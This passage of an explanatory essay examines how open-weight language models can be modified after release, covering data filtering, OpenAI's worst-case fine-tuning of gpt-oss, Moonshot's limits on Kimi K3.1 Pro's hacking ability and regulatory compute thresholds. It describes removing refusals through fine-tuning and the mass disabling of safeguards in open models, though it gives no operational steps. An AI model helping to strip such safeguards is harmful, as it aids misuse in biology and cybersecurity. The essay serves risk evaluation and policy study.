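Retrieval may not fully replace knowledge, though. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers on the web, and that the same may be true of models. A model with no knowledge of a field might search for the wrong things or rely on a bad source. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers chose the right abstract for the model, so the experiment didn't test this. Casper and colleagues know of no direct comparison between a large model with knowledge of a field and one that has to look everything up.

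### Skill from practice

Reinforcement learning adds few facts, because a model is never rewarded for an answer it never produces, but it can make the model much better at using what it knows. For example, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

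Moonshot also tried to limit the new model's hacking ability by removing cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The measures doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

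K3.1 Pro is a derivative of the open-weight model Kimi K3. An evaluation of K3 would have underestimated K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, even though the derivative's developers were trying to limit that ability. Few other organizations could match Moonshot's resources, so this doesn't show what an ordinary user could achieve, but it does show that a derivative can score higher than the original model.

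The 90.5% figure is also a rough estimate of what a well-equipped developer could get from a derivative of K3.1 Pro without the restrictions, since the starting point is much the same. Removing data during post-training would not erase what K3 had already learned in pretraining, and general coding skill overlaps heavily with hacking skill. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

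### Knowledge behind refusals

A safety evaluation can miss knowledge that a model has. A model that declines to answer will score low on a test of hazardous knowledge even if it knows the answers. A little fine-tuning can undo these refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Developers of open-weight models have often assessed possible harm by measuring the share of unsafe requests a model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable adversary could make the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

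### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They played this role themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release the resulting models.

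The retrained model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it was more capable and partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of long written questions, the model prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts.

| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three |
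| OpenAI o3 | Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About level on average |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing | SecureBio's tests | About 3–5 points ahead |
| Human experts | Long written questions | Ahead |
| Human experts | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Behind |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3, which it offered only through its own services, to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss also did worse than o3 overall in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

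Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss for harm but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. They acknowledge that this underestimates how dangerous the others could become. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their case for release. But the worst case for the other models remains unknown.

The study supports part of the argument. Even with expert trainers and data aimed at the weakness, the model remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. In cybersecurity, a brief trial of supervised fine-tuning had little effect. However, OpenAI had to run the experiment to learn this, because the original model's score of zero on the written questions did not indicate what the retrained model could do.

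### Half as much biology

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the cut mattered by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models scored similarly on general tests. After the researchers removed o4-mini's refusals too, the models also performed similarly in biology, so halving the data left no visible deficit.

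The EntiGraph experiments make this less surprising. In them, each doubling of the training text added roughly the same number of points to accuracy. If pretraining behaves similarly, halving the text on a subject would remove only the gain from the last of many doublings. Many facts would still appear often enough for the model to learn them. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more than half of the relevant text. The comparison with o4-mini is also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models differed only in their training data.

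Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may also be reassuring, since an adversary might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That inference is weak, because if gpt-oss already knew about as much biology as o4-mini, the cut had left no gap in its knowledge for extra text to fill. The result doesn't show how much a model would gain from text on a subject it had never learned.

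Casper and colleagues interpret the gpt-oss result as evidence that how well filtering works depends on how a developer does it. They add that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering, so it is hard to tell which differences matter.

### One model at one date

The study gives an estimate for one gpt-oss model, attacked with mid-2025 methods. The model's weights won't change, but later adversaries will have better training techniques, better search tools, and stronger models to write their training text. Other modifications, such as merging several models or removing some of a model's weights, can also weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested these modifications against defenses designed to resist tampering.

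As with the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, a more skilled team might get further. Wallace and colleagues tried to make their experiment a realistic upper estimate by using methods and data that few outsiders had. Their failed attempt is therefore far more informative than an amateur's would be, but it doesn't guarantee that others would fail.

The standards of comparison aged quickly too. When the study appeared, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High risk in biology. Wallace and colleagues judged even the best released models to be well below High risk in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute later reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks built to test hacking ability. No open-weight model had reached this level before, though neither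 model completed the institute's hardest network. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed models on such tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A reassuring result about gpt-oss therefore shows very little about K3.1 Pro.

OpenAI also relied partly on the fact that other open-weight models were already about as capable. This comparison is a sensible way to judge how much harm one release adds, but using it repeatedly could justify a long series of small increases in capability, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" has the same weakness, because that frontier keeps moving.

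### What factual tests leave out

A full measure of what a model and its derivatives know would not establish how dangerous they are, because causing physical harm usually also takes hands-on skill, materials, and a long series of steps that all have to go right. A written test can cover practical know-how only to the extent that someone has written it down. Two tests in the gpt-oss study targeted such know-how, one covering what experts know but rarely write down and the other covering how to troubleshoot experiments, but models answered both in text.

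Reliability over many steps is easy to underestimate. Suppose a task has n steps and a person gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the whole task is

chance of success = pⁿ

With p at 95% and 20 steps, the chance of completing the whole task is only 36%. If the person always notices a failed step and can try it once more, each step succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and the chance of completing the task rises to 95%. In this example, noticing errors matters far more than a modest improvement in knowledge, since raising p to 97% without second attempts would increase the chance of success only to 54%.

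This supports the view that facts are seldom the main obstacle. Many are in published papers, where a model with retrieval can find them. If people mainly lack skill, materials and the ability to notice mistakes, then keeping facts out of a model's weights addresses the wrong problem, as does worrying about fine-tuning that restores them. The protocol tests fit this view, since even the retrained gpt-oss fell short of experts at finding errors, which people need to do to correct a failed attempt and try again.

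One counterargument is that knowledge and practical ability overlap. A person has to know what a correct result looks like to notice a wrong one. A model that knows a field might supply that judgment, or at least help its user search for the right things. Models can also improve at practical tasks, as the retrained gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro both did. The argument about physical obstacles hardly applies to hacking, where a model can carry out every step in software, read the error messages and try again.

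The reply is convincing for cybersecurity. For biology it is plausible, but written tests can't show how far a model's advice would make up for a novice's lack of laboratory experience. A low score on a factual test is therefore better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, provided the model wasn't refusing to answer and could look things up. The danger also depends on other people's decisions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack.

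### What developers publish

Worst-case tests like OpenAI's were very rare in 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the published documentation for ten widely downloaded open-weight language models, each from a different organization, and recorded which safeguards it mentioned.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
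| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing deliberately modified versions | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model and its derivatives | 0 of 10 |

Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release. They caution that developers may use safeguards without mentioning them. Some of the six mentions of data selection are less encouraging because they concern the examples used in later training, not the pretraining text.

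The review was published in 2026 but counted downloads only up to October 2025, so it doesn't describe current practice. Some later releases came with more safety work. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company assessed its Inkling models and proposes asking both whether a model is safe and whether those who must defend against its misuse are ready for it. The company favors releasing models in stages, which none of the ten developers in the review had reported doing. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

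Moonshot's comparison of two versions of K3.1 Pro was another advance because it measured the effect of a safeguard. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this section of the announcement unusually frank, but noted that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report. The comparison shows how much ability Moonshot held back, but not how much of it an adversary could restore.

Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on December 1 and promoted its open weights as a way for customers to adapt it with their own data. According to the launch post, Ergo outperformed two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on a private set of software tasks. It is unclear whether Amazon or Moonshot also retrained its model to be harmful as a test before release. Neither launch clearly changes the 2025 finding that gpt-oss was the only model tested this way, but a new survey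 would be needed to establish that this is still true.

Developers have limited incentives to run adversarial fine-tuning experiments, which take expertise and computation and could produce alarming results that delay or prevent a release. Casper and colleagues also note that private companies have little reason to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, since any safeguard will resist only a limited amount of tampering.

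### A rule based on computation

Regulators also have to decide when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies such a model normally counts as the provider of a new one, with legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate how much the original used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead.

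For a given model, the computation that ordinary training uses is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so earlier experiments can show whether more computation means more added knowledge. The shares below for the two Llama 3 models assume Meta pretrained each on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Modification | Approximate share of original training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, EntiGraph text | 0.007% | 16.7 points on questions about the source collection |
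| 3-billion-parameter protein model, excluded viral sequences | 0.3–0.4% | Full recovery of filtered ability |
| Llama 2 70B, medical text (Meditron) | Less than 5% | 1.4 points on four medical tests |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text generated from all of Wikipedia | About 50% | 16.2 points on obscure facts |

Only the Wikipedia run exceeded a third. The gains come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but they still show that a modification can add a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject with a tiny fraction of the original computation. Hazardous subjects can be narrow. A developer who repeats each fact in a single wording can also use a lot of computation and add almost no usable knowledge. Removing refusals adds no knowledge but can greatly change what the model will do for its users.

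Using a very large amount of computation to modify a model is a reasonable sign that someone has built a substantially different one, since a derivative that learned facts from across Wikipedia needed trillions of tokens. Computation is also easier to measure than knowledge, and a rule about legal duties needs a threshold that honest companies can apply before they start training. But a modification below the threshold is not necessarily harmless.

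A rule based on what a model can do would address the concern more directly. China proposed export controls of this kind in October 2026. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. But such a rule requires someone to test each model, and people upload new derivatives every day.

Even identifying derivative models is difficult. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the ancestry of models on a large sharing site such as Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. Existing methods mostly assume that each model has a single parent, so they don't handle merged models. Fine-tuning can also erase the watermarks that developers use to identify their models. A developer's best opportunity to learn what its model could become is therefore before it publishes the weights.
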